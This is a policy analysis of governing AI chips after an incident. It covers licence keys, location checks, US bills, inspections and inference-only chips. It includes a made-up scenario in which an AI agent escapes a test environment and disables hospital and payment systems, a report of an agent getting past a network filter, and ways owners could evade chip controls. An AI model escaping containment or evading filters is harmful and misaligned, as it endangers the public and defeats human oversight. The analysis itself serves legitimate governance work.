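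An emergency order could still limit the damage from these delays by restricting which chips factories can sell in the meantime. If production continued as usual for three years while engineers finished a hardware licence, the stock of chips that can't be licensed would grow about twelvefold. If new chips could be sold only with the firmware licence installed, nearly all of that growth would have at least some protection. But the firmware would have to be ready first, which would take perhaps a year, and the stock would more than double in that time.

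Governments can require licensing features on new chips and leave them unused until they are needed, as CNAS noted in 2024. If every AI chip sold since January 2025 had carried a dormant licence check, about 81% of the world's AI computing capacity would have one by January 2027, assuming capacity kept growing 2.3-fold a year.

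## Who would hold the keys, and would states and chipmakers accept them?

A dormant licence check does nothing until a government starts requiring licences. After that, whoever holds the private key for signing them decides which chips keep working. The key holder could be the chipmaker, one government, an international body, or several governments that must sign together. If the key holder refuses or fails to sign a new licence, the chip stops when its current allowance runs out.

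| Key holder | Whose chips it can stop | If it refuses or doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|
| The chipmaker | Any licensed chip of its own design, in any country | Its customers' chips stop, even if the cause is a bankruptcy or a cyberattack |
| One government | Any chip in the scheme, including those abroad | Foreign owners can only negotiate or try to break the lock |
| An international body | Any chip in a member state | Depends on whether renewal is automatic or needs a vote |
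| Several governments, all of which must sign | Any one of them can stop any chip | One refusal or one broken server is enough |
| Several governments, most of which must sign | A large enough minority can stop any chip | The chips keep running if enough of the others sign |

Leaving the key with the chipmaker would be simplest, since a firmware licence needs the manufacturer's cooperation anyway. But Nvidia could stop only Nvidia chips, and Google, which trains its own models on AI chips it designs, would be licensing itself. The US government could also probably order an American chipmaker to withhold licences, so a foreign buyer would see little difference between a key held by Nvidia and one held by the government.

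A single government can decide quickly and has courts to review its decisions. It could also use the key to punish a company that criticises it or to protect a favoured one. Publishing the criteria for refusal and splitting the key between a regulator and a court would help prevent this. These safeguards would be most likely to fail just after an incident, when officials want to act within hours and judges are reluctant to second-guess them.

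For an international body, the default rule for renewing licences matters more than where it keeps the key. If its staff renew licences unless the members vote to stop, a deadlock leaves the chips running, whereas if each renewal needs a vote, a deadlock shuts them down. Under the first rule, a veto like the one in the UN Security Council would let the United States or China block any vote to stop its own chips.

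Sharing the licensing key achieves little unless, as Petrie and Aarne propose, firmware updates need several signatures too.

### How many governments should have to sign?

Suppose five governments each hold one key, and in any given week each has a 2% chance of failing to sign because of some technical or administrative fault. If the faults are independent, the number of signatures required makes an enormous difference:

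| Signatures required | Governments needed to block a licence | Chance that faults block renewal in a given week |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.008%, or about once in 250 years |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 0.4%, or about once in five years |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 10%, or about once in ten weeks |

A spare licence on each chip would cover most of these faults, but not a deliberate refusal that lasts for months.

Requiring three of five keys looks best on these figures, but it wouldn't reassure a country that expects to be outvoted. If the United States and two allies held three of the keys, they could license their own chips and refuse China's. China would be protected only if every licence required its signature, and the United States would presumably demand the same. Rivals therefore seem likely to end up with a fragile arrangement in which either side can block every licence.

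Supporters of shared control consider that mutual veto its main advantage because it makes restraint credible. It would also ease Catalini's doubt that China would wait for American laboratories, since neither country would have to rely on the other's goodwill if both had to sign. If one country found the other breaking the agreement, it could stop signing, and the violator's licensed chips would run out of allowance.

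The veto may be more valuable to one side than the other, though. Suppose one country has 10 million licensed chips and the other has 2 million. If each refuses to sign for the other, both fleets stop, but the first country loses five times as much computing. The second might be tempted to use its signature as leverage in an unrelated dispute, such as one over tariffs.

Each country could protect itself by keeping a reserve of signed licences. This would probably make the scheme much easier to accept, but with a six-month reserve, refusing new licences would have no effect for six months. In that time, the 96,000 chips in the earlier example could finish six runs of 10^26 FLOP. A reserve of a few weeks seems a better compromise, if the governments can bear the risk.

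The cryptography for requiring several signatures is well established, but nobody has applied it to AI chips on this scale.

### Is a chip licence a kill switch?

In 2025, Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in the H20, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia responded that its chips contained no kill switches or backdoors and that adding them would be a bad idea, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. American proposals to track exported chips seem to have added to China's suspicions.

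Transformer points out that tracking a chip's location needs neither a kill switch nor a backdoor. This is a good defence of location checks but not of chip licences, because a licence check lets somebody disable a chip remotely by declining to renew its licence.

Defenders of licensing can reply that a licence check, unlike a secret backdoor, would be public, documented and open to inspection. But the power to stop the chip would remain, and a thief with the signing key could also misuse it. Nvidia's objection is therefore partly right, and a government that wants chip licences has to argue that the benefit is worth this risk.

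China has a further reason for distrust, because the key holder might be a rival. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* describes Beijing's repeated complaints that current American chip bills use trade and technology as weapons. Those bills give China no say in how the controls work, so its complaints are weak evidence of how it would respond to a scheme in which it held one of the keys. Even then, it would still have to trust hardware designed by an American company.

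### Nvidia has moved on tracking

The chip industry has been only slightly more willing to discuss tracking chips than switching them off. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the act and has designed chips, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account.

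The Center for AI Safety Action Fund notes that working prototypes exist on the H100. It accuses the trade associations of creating a catch-22 by demanding proof that tracking works worldwide before anyone may require it. The complaint is fair, even though the group campaigns for the act. A trial on exported chips in a few countries would answer most questions about feasibility.

Nvidia's later actions fit Foster's account. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips and can show which country they are in. Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. It can also track locations for US government audits. The announcement came after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned for eleven days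 over his links to an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under criminal investigation for suspected chip smuggling. Megaspeed says it complies with export rules. Nvidia has become more willing to track chips, at least under heavy political pressure, but it doesn't seem to have changed its mind about disabling them.

### Location checks, export licences and chip licences

Discussions of chip security often mix up three controls with quite different effects.

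| Control | What it governs | If the owner doesn't comply | Position in US law, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | Where a company may ship chips and, in some cases, whom it may serve with them | Officials can investigate and prosecute, but the chip keeps working | In force |
| Location check | Whether a chip is where it should be | Officials learn that something may be wrong, but the chip keeps working | One option in the pending Chip Security Act |
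| Chip licence | Whether the chip may compute | The chip slows down or stops | No known requirement |

The Commerce Department's rule of 19 November 2026 covers shipments, but it can also require an export licence when a data-centre operator starts using chips already on site to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). This comes closer to governing use than a simple ban on shipments does, but no signal reaches the chip if the operator ignores the rule.

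The usual location check works by timing. A server at a known site sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with its private key. Signals can't travel faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance. For a reply that takes 10 milliseconds:

(300,000 km per second × 0.010 seconds) ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip can't be in China, because even Sanya, on China's southern coast, is about 1,900 km away. An owner can make a chip look further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look nearer without extracting its private key and putting the key in a closer machine. The check gives only a rough location, but that is enough to show whether a chip has probably stayed in the right country.

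The scheme would also be cheap. Transformer cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million and that the scheme would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would therefore cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. But an owner could disconnect the chip to avoid the check and continue training, and officials would know only that the chip had stopped responding. A chip that needed an offline licence would eventually stop working even if it were disconnected.

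### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act is meant to help find smuggled chips. On 4 December 2026, Eastland reported that congressional leaders had cleared it, with minimal changes, for the final version of the annual defence bill, along with two other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. Her sources were anonymous, and the final text wasn't yet public. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law, although the White House could still ask for changes.

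Reports disagree about what the Chip Security Act requires. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, relying on a press release from House supporters, said the version a House committee passed in March 2026 mandated location verification. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes that version, in which location verification is only one of about four options. Rehman admits to having no legal experience, but the quoted wording is clear enough.

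A later text supports Rehman's reading. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed adding the act to the House defence bill in June. Under this amendment, Commerce would require every covered AI chip sent to or transferred within a foreign country to have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether anyone has diverted it to a forbidden destination. The mechanism could be:

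- periodic audits or inventories where the chips are installed
- regular statements from a trusted company that it still has all its chips
- a timed location check with a known server
- another method that Commerce considers reliable.

Eastland's description of the version headed for the final bill, which requires either location tracking or inventory monitoring, also leaves Commerce a choice.

Huizenga's amendment does not direct Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or to apply the rules to chips inside the United States. So the act would not require chip licences or cover the Texas data centre where OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra.

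Read strictly, the act doesn't require a kill switch, but it doesn't forbid one either. Under another passage, Commerce must study ways to prevent "unauthorized use" and may later require improved mechanisms. A lawyer might try to argue that this covers a licence check, but the passage would be a weak basis for such a large power, and chipmakers would almost certainly challenge it in court.

The act could still help a future licensing scheme. It would let Commerce keep a record of where exported chips are and who uses them. Rehman argues that this record should be compulsory because it would help to verify a later treaty. The act would also require Commerce to estimate the cost of defeating the security methods at scale, a figure missing from Petrie's plans.

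If the June text became law at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have until late July 2027 to report on possible mechanisms and until the end of 2027 to start requiring them. The original bill of May 2025 allowed only 180 days. The first assessment of improved mechanisms would be due by the end of 2028, and any requirement to use them could come as late as the end of 2030. Rehman wants the public to press Commerce to move faster, which the law would allow because these dates are only deadlines.

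### Foster's plan for chips that won't start

Foster has wanted more than chip tracking from the beginning. In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), he described a bill that would track exported chips and prevent them from starting up if they weren't properly licensed under export controls. He acknowledged that preventing startup would be technically harder. The Chip Security Act, introduced later that month, included tracking but not the startup block.

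He now plans to try again in 2027. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), the new bill would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. This seems to be the closest any American lawmaker has come to proposing chip licences. To be useful after an AI incident, the rules would have to cover chips in the United States, and the licences would have to expire, because the government couldn't later stop a chip that checks its export status only once. He hasn't published these details.

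Even without those features, Foster's bill would make manufacturers build much of what a chip licence needs, including a signed permission tied to one chip and a check that the owner can't easily skip. Extending it to domestic chips would then be mostly a legal and political problem.

### Would customers switch to Chinese chips?

Opponents of chip security mechanisms fear that foreign customers will stop trusting American chips and buy from Huawei instead. The US government wants other countries to rely on American AI hardware, and a surveillance requirement could defeat that aim.

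The usual reply is that the alternatives aren't good enough. Transformer described Huawei as far behind its American competitors in quality and scale in 2025. There is also evidence that Chinese companies badly want American chips. Fernholz, in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*, reports Epoch AI's estimate that about two million advanced chips entered China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes to hide their destination. But Nvidia calls the diversion of controlled products insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has. If Epoch's estimate is even roughly right, many buyers will put up with a lot of inconvenience to get these chips.

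This reply is fairly convincing for location checks but weaker for chip licences, because a licensed chip might stop working during a political dispute, unlike one that is only tracked. A foreign government could reasonably prefer a slower chip that nobody abroad can stop, at least for its hospitals and armed forces. Giving that government one of the required signatures would make things worse in one respect, because every other signatory could then also stop its chips by refusing to sign. A guaranteed reserve of licences would probably reassure it more.

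The supply of alternatives is also growing. Chinese manufacturers reportedly planned to triple their AI chip output in 2026. Huizenga's amendment would let Commerce waive the requirements if they burdened American competitiveness too much and enough foreign chips fell outside the rules. A waiver could protect Nvidia's sales, but it would also remove the controls just as chips outside them became plentiful.

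### Chips made outside the scheme

American companies design most leading AI chips and TSMC makes them in Taiwan, so the American and Taiwanese governments could reach most new production by regulating a few companies. The June amendment targets the designers and doesn't direct Commerce to regulate companies that only manufacture. A chip designed and made in China won't have an American licence check, so a refusal from Washington won't affect it.

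Slower chips don't prevent a large run either. If a Chinese chip does half as much useful work as an H100, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 192,000 chip-months instead of 96,000, so 32,000 such chips could complete it in six months. Their owner would need more electricity and better engineering to connect them, but a government could provide both.

Smuggled chips may have the hardware to support a firmware licence, but their owners hid them from export officials and have no reason to install one. Two million of these chips would be enough for about twenty clusters the size of the one that trained Astra, if anyone could bring them together.

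The US government can stop its own companies from training after an incident even if every chip in China remains unlicensed, as long as those companies can't easily train there. But if it wants a worldwide limit, Chinese chips could defeat the scheme. American companies would then ask why they should stop while a competitor continues, and the government might well give in.

One response is to slow Chinese production. Schneider, Patel and Nanos, in *Jensen Out, MATCH Act In*, argue that controls on chipmaking equipment work better than controls on chips or models. The Match Act, one of the bills attached to the defence package with the Chip Security Act, would tighten equipment controls and press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. The latest version would require foreign suppliers to get US permission to service restricted machines already in China, while an earlier version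 would have banned that work. Equipment controls might gain several years, but they also give China another reason to build its own supply chain and to doubt that the United States would share control fairly.

Renting out chips is another way to keep some control over them, and Schneider and colleagues discuss it as a kind of kill switch. If Chinese companies train on chips in a Malaysian data centre, the operator can close their accounts without any special hardware. But the more the United States restricts such rentals, the less of this leverage it has.

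The remaining option is for China to put licence checks in its own chips and give other governments a share in the signing. The United States would then have to trust Huawei's hardware, just as China is expected to trust Nvidia's. Each country would need inspectors in the other's factories, or at least the right to take apart randomly chosen chips. China might agree if it received the same power over American chips and feared an uncontrolled AI system more than an American veto.

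## What could a government do in the first weeks, months and years after an incident?

An incident could create that fear within days. In an invented scenario with round numbers, an AI agent escapes from a developer's test environment and knocks out hospital and payment systems in two rival states, A and B. State A has 5 million AI chips and State B has 500,000, which matches the roughly tenfold gap in computing power between American and Chinese companies that Fist, Khan and colleagues report in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. The two governments quickly agree to halt every training run above 10^26 FLOP.

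A company in State A has just started a new run on 100,000 chips. At the working speed in the earlier examples, it gets through:

10^5 chips × 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP per day

The run will pass the limit in 29 days. No chip in either state needs a licence, and no developer can yet prove to a rival how it trained a model of this size.

### The first weeks

State A can order the company to stop, make cloud operators close accounts, cut the power to a data centre, and send inspectors to check that the chips are idle. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer of RAND, who calls a local cutoff "probably technically trivial" because someone only has to unplug a cable. Vermeer thinks a global cutoff would be almost impossible.

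The government can also stop chip shipments. This doesn't affect the 5 million chips already in place, but if that stock doubles every ten months, a month of deliveries adds about 7%, or 360,000 chips. Those new chips could together finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in eight days.

Shutting down whole data centres would also cut off hospitals and banks that rely on AI. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a milder stopgap, requiring companies to use all their compute on inference for outside customers. This seems workable for a few weeks, because auditors could compare the chips' work with customers' bills. After that, a company might get around the rule by paying a friendly customer to generate text for reinforcement learning.

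In June 2026 the US government showed how fast an order can work. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said the government believed it had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company disputed that this justified a recall, but on 12 June it announced that it had disabled both models for every customer, presumably because it had no quick way to check everyone's nationality.

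The developers also paused some training themselves. On 18 August, four weeks after disclosing its part in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning used to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from 31 August, describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier reinforcement-learning environments. By 25 September, OpenAI had announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed that decision to an agent that got past a network filter five days earlier.

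These responses were quick, but they are weak evidence for the scenario because the companies cooperated. Anthropic obeyed an order it disagreed with, and it controlled the servers. The June directive dealt with access to finished models, so Anthropic could have kept training new ones. The public mostly had to rely on the companies' statements that they had paused training. The responses didn't show how long it would take to stop a company that refused, or to convince a rival government that the chips had stopped.

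### Sending inspectors into the labs

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes using human inspectors to solve the problem of convincing a rival. Under "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could walk through the data centres, question staff, and read messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but they couldn't change anything. Most AI companies already record much of this, so granting access could be quick.

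Inspectors could also enforce rules that can't be written into a chip licence. These rules might limit how long AI agents work unsupervised, or allow further training for medical tasks but not for hacking. The commentary argues that joint inspections alone could support a slowdown for many years while engineers develop better tools.

That seems too optimistic. Inspectors can only watch the labs they know about, so the plan still depends on finding the chips through chipmakers' sales records, satellite images and electricity data. The commentary also argues that inspections would reveal little that spies can't already steal. This is plausible for training methods, which employees carry from one company to another, but less so for the weights of the model that caused the incident, because an inspector who copied them would have the whole model. The American and Soviet inspectors whom the commentary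 cites as a precedent were counting warheads, which can't be copied the way weights can.

If the two sides can't agree on inspections like these, Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, a state could switch off or disconnect its chips and let the rival's inspectors confirm that they have no power. Inspectors don't need to understand AI to check this, but the state would lose every useful service running on those chips.

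### What the first weeks leave unchecked

In the scenario, the company stops on day 10, with 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP completed. It still has the unfinished weights and could resume training from them later. A government can order the company to delete them, but Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Training normally leaves many copies of the weights on different chips, along with saved checkpoints, and the largest open models take up only about a terabyte.

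*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that controls on training become less relevant once dangerous systems exist, because governments then have to control inference. This limit matters most if the model behind the incident was already finished. A dishonest employee with a copy of the weights could run the model on a small cluster that no inspector visits.

The other gap is unreported chips. If State B hides 50,000 chips, a tenth of its total, it can use them to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 58 days. State A could hide the same number by leaving out only 1% of its chips. State A's records therefore need to be much more complete than State B's to provide the same reassurance, although people usually worry about State B's secrecy. Military data centres are an obvious hiding place in both countries.

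### The first year

During the first year, the two states can add some checks to chips already in use. Commitments are probably the easiest to add because they need only software. State A could order every large developer to preserve its training records immediately and, from then on, to publish hashes of its checkpoints, data order and settings. Auditors could later replay parts of the declared runs, at least where each government audits its own companies.

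The commitments would provide little evidence about models trained before the order. A developer could train one of these models further and declare only the new computation. If the old model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer adds another 9 × 10^25, each part is below the limit, but the total of 1.8 × 10^26 exceeds it. The rule therefore has to count the computation used to produce the starting weights, and for old models the verifier may have to accept an estimate.

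The chipmaker could also sign a firmware update that adds a licence check, though earlier estimates suggest it would take about a year at best. If 90% of State A's chips had the update by the end of the first year, 500,000 would still lack it. Those chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in six days, if anyone could connect them. Smugglers wouldn't install the update, so at this stage licences would mainly restrain owners whom the government could already restrain fairly easily.

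A government would be reluctant to install an update signed by a company in another country, because that company could then disable the government's chips. A US national security memorandum from June 2026, quoted by Just Security, directs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on. The Pentagon would therefore probably demand an exemption from any licence that a rival had to sign. China would surely want one too, and each exemption would leave data centres that the other side couldn't check.

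Network taps can't be used to stop a chip, so rivals may find them easier to accept. The two states could start with their largest declared clusters and use guarded machines to recompute samples of the recorded traffic. But this work would be very hard to staff. Fist and colleagues write that no AI verification technology is mature yet and that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on it. An emergency programme could borrow engineers from chip companies and AI labs, but they would have to learn how a hostile owner might attack the equipment.

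By the end of the year, the two states might have decent evidence about declared runs in large data centres. They still couldn't rule out a hidden cluster, and a state could tamper with the equipment at its own tapped sites between inspections.

### The second year and after

In later years, new chips could come with built-in licences, and developers might be able to prove that their training runs matched what they declared, without revealing their models. The agreement would have to last until then. *Agreements Have a Clock* models how long two countries would want to keep it, and the results are rather discouraging.

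In the model's main example, one country is six months behind the other when both pause. If the follower then cheats while the leader stays paused, it needs 12 months to catch up. That is longer than its original lag because most of its early progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. But compute in the model doubles every six months, so a follower that started cheating two years into the pause would need only 5.74 months.

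The leader therefore has less and less time to discover the cheating and respond, and both countries have to spend more on monitoring to deter it. Once deterrence costs more than a country gains from the pause, that country no longer has a reason to stay. In the example, this happens when the follower could catch up in less than 6.89 months. The model's answers depend heavily on the cost of monitoring:

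| Assumption | How long both countries have reason to cooperate |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both also commit to verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation isn't worthwhile even at the start |

The paper calls its calibration illustrative and assumes how much each government values the outcomes, so its figures shouldn't be read as a forecast. The direction of the effect is more believable than the exact month. The result also fits poorly with the hardware timetable, because chips with built-in controls would take perhaps four to eight years to replace the old ones. The agreement would therefore have to rely on inspectors, taps and firmware for much longer than 19 months. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, includes a five-year US–China pause.

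In the model, the two states could also gain time by no longer adding chips that can train models, because the time available depends on how fast compute grows. The follower's research would then speed up much less during the pause. State A could simply extend its stop on shipments, though this would also hold back new AI services.

Some things would remain hard to verify even with new chips and working proofs. If algorithms improve at the slower rate that Barnett cites, then three years after the incident a group with 1,000 old chips would need about three and a half months to match a training run that once took 10^26 FLOP. A chipmaker could also hide a backdoor that would let its own state cheat with chips that pass every inspection.

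### A pause button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes one of the best-known proposals for a long halt, a "Compute Pause Button" that would block training above a set amount of compute. It combines controls in the chips with records of who owns them and laws on who may make or buy them. The technical controls include offline licences, caps on FLOP, and "fixed sets" that limit which chips can work together.

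The proposal compares its controls with tax collection. A chip licence works like an employer withholding income tax before paying wages, and proof-of-training works like the tax office auditing the accounts later. The later check is still needed because an owner who breaks the chip's lock can avoid the licence.

The white paper mentions thresholds that regulators often discuss, such as 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 FLOP per second for a cluster. A cluster just below the second threshold has about 100,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second each. At 40% utilisation, it would perform 10^25 FLOP in under three days, so a limit on cluster size couldn't replace the cap on the run. The white paper suggests that an expert panel revise the limit regularly to keep up with better algorithms, lowering it when a model achieves the same results with less compute on a broad set of tests.

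In the first weeks, a government would have laws and a few sales records but no working chip controls, yet it could still stop most domestic training runs. The white paper therefore overstates the case when it compares chip controls, ownership records and laws to the legs of a tripod, which falls over if one is missing. Combining all three makes more sense as a plan for the third or fourth year. The white paper accepts that some of the hardware mechanisms aren't ready for use.

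### A pause built into the chips

In October 2026, Fithian, Holliday and their co-authors proposed a "hardwired pause", which would replace training-capable chips with inference-only ones. Three of them argue in Mint that a global pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. They would allow internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could still use training-capable chips for declared work.

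The plan has one large advantage over chip licensing, which is that an inference-only chip needs no regular permission to run, so nobody can switch it off by withholding permission. A foreign hospital could rely on it even during a dispute with the US government. The plan would also slow the growth in training compute that makes a pause harder to maintain.

How well it works depends on the chip. The most restrictive kind has a finished model's weights built into its circuits. A Toronto company called Taalas has made one, the HC1, which contains an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, according to *Hardwired*. By the company's own figures, which nobody had independently tested, it produces about 17,000 tokens a second per user, 74 times as many as an Nvidia H200. A chip like this can't train a new frontier model. Running a large model this way would take many chips, about 50 of the same capacity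 for a model with 405 billion parameters. If engineers later found a dangerous flaw in the model, they couldn't replace its main weights. They could load a small set of extra weights into the HC1's memory, which might help fix the flaw, but the same feature would let an owner change how an approved model behaves.

A programmable inference chip could run different approved models, but it would be harder to stop people from training on it. Holliday explains in Nautilus that the chips would restrict some operations that training needs. But most of the backward pass consists of matrix multiplications, which inference also needs, so a determined owner might find a slow way to train with the operations the chip still allows. The design needs to make this too slow to be worthwhile, and red teams should test that on real chips before anyone relies on the restriction.

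Even inference-only chips that worked perfectly could generate text for training models on older chips, so the plan still needs a census of existing chips and some way to govern them. Fithian tells Nautilus that China as a whole has less hardware than OpenAI, which would make a large secret training run there difficult.

Mint acknowledges that an incomplete census could undermine the pause, and that developers of frontier models could become privileged monopolists without further regulation. A company whose model was already built into millions of chips would be particularly hard to compete with. China might also object to freezing development while American models were ahead. Holliday says that the United States could pause alone for a while and that this might get China interested, but the ten-year version assumes that both countries agree.

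### Kill-switch laws

The proposed AI Kill Switch Act is narrower and closer to what a government would need on the first day. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), the bill of 23 July 2026 would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown in steps that match the incident's severity. Developers would also have to report incidents and preserve forensic records.

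According to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, the bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model trained with a large amount of compute, and defying an emergency order could cost them up to $20 million a day. For a company earning $500 million, that maximum is about fifteen times its daily revenue from the model. A much larger company could perhaps afford to pay for a while, so the government would still need a way to cut off the servers itself.

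The bill might not cover a dangerous training run, since Tom's Hardware and Lieu's office both describe it in terms of deployed models. It also might not have covered the Fable 5 case, although Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to it. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* lists two triggers: a loss-of-control event, and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. A newly discovered way around a model's safeguards doesn't clearly meet either. The bill was still in committee in mid-September, according to Hall.

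Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at Berkeley, describes a hardware version to Hall. Each data-centre chip would need a message from the authorities every minute and would stop without it. This is a chip licence that expires after one minute. With an eight-day licence, 100,000 chips could do another 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP before stopping. That is acceptable for enforcing a training limit of 10^26 FLOP, but eight days is far too long when an AI agent is attacking a hospital. With a one-minute licence, however, any short network failure could shut down the hospital's own AI systems.

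In September 2026 the UK government rejected calls for an AI kill switch, as Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The quotation in the headline continues "created in the US". Most of the leading developers are outside the UK, so a British law could stop servers in Britain but not a model running in Texas. This is a good reason not to rely on a national switch alone, but a less convincing reason to have none, because the government might still want to isolate a compromised data centre at home.

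The proposals therefore mostly control different things:

| Proposal | What it controls | What it needs first | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Pause Button | Training above a compute limit | Chip controls, a chip register and new laws | Existing chips without the controls |
| Hardwired pause | The supply of chips that can train | Inference-only chips and a chip census | Old chips during the replacement |
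| AI Kill Switch Act | Deployed models at large companies | Shutdown controls in the companies' own systems | Training runs and stolen copies |
| Whole-lab inspection | Work at known AI companies | Inspectors and permission to enter | Labs and clusters that nobody has declared |

### The case for building the tools early

Barnett argues for early action because governments can't reverse some losses. He thinks they could recover from successful attacks on monitoring equipment, but would find it difficult to round up chips that had spread too widely, and almost impossible to undo algorithmic progress or the release of a dangerous model. He doesn't expect a clear warning before any of these losses becomes permanent, so he would start tracking chips and developing monitoring now, and steer small buyers towards renting chips in large data centres.

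The case for starting a chip register early is strong, because old sales and transfers become harder to trace each year. The same is true of licence checks, because every chip sold without one adds to the stock that hardware controls can't reach.

Preparation may also make the response less drastic. Fist and colleagues warn that "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing if verification doesn't improve. Two rivals that can't tell permitted training from forbidden training may have to stop all training, and if they can't tell training from inference, they may have to switch off the chips. In the Fable 5 case, the US government acted without a suitable tool, and an order about foreigners ended up cutting off Americans too. Lieu complains that there were no options between doing nothing and a shutdown "felt around the world".

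### The case against

Research is the cheapest part. Fist and colleagues estimate that a modern AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack over $3 million, and an ideal prototyping cluster perhaps tens of millions. These sums are small compared with the cost of a frontier training run. Putting the tools into ordinary use would cost much more, through lost sales abroad, failed license renewals, and new firmware that an attacker could exploit. Owners would bear those costs every year, even if no incident happened.

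A stronger objection is that officials could misuse a dormant licence check in ordinary times. Just Security describes suspicions that senior American officials favour certain companies for personal and political reasons. A licence check would give such officials a much more powerful tool than an export rule. Foreign governments have also noticed the risk. After the June directive, the French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau wrote that a nation relying on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Careful rules and shared keys would reduce this danger, but a later government could abandon them.

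Vermeer has nearly the opposite worry. He tells Hall that people have an incentive not to use a kill switch, even one that is easy to build, because a shutdown disrupts operations and weakens their competitive position. Both problems could occur in the same country, since a government might readily switch off a foreign customer or an unpopular company but hesitate to stop a favored domestic one.

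Governments could also commit to the wrong design. They might spend five years putting licences into chips to limit pre-training, and then find that the danger comes from small clusters fine-tuning stolen models. Manufacturers can't change circuits already in use, and companies that have paid for one system will resist replacing it. Fist and colleagues aren't sure that the benefits of pacing AI outweigh the drawbacks, so they favour measures that would be cheap or useful even if the feared risks never appeared. They also want to avoid creating a regulator that is likely to misuse its power.

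These objections are much stronger against some tools than others. Governments could start now on a chip register, a way to preserve training records, and a test cluster, none of which would let anyone switch off a hospital's chips. The arguments for and against installing dormant licences are much more evenly balanced. Delay leaves more chips that licensing can never control, but an untested lock could create a new way to disable chips.

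Fist and colleagues recommend a competition that would help to settle whether the lock is good enough. Each team would get a small cluster, drawing less than a megawatt, and sign mock agreements about how to use it. Teams would develop their own verification tools and win prizes for breaking the agreements unnoticed or for proving that another team had broken them. If a team with a modest budget managed to cheat for months without being caught, a government would learn this before putting the same tools into millions of chips.
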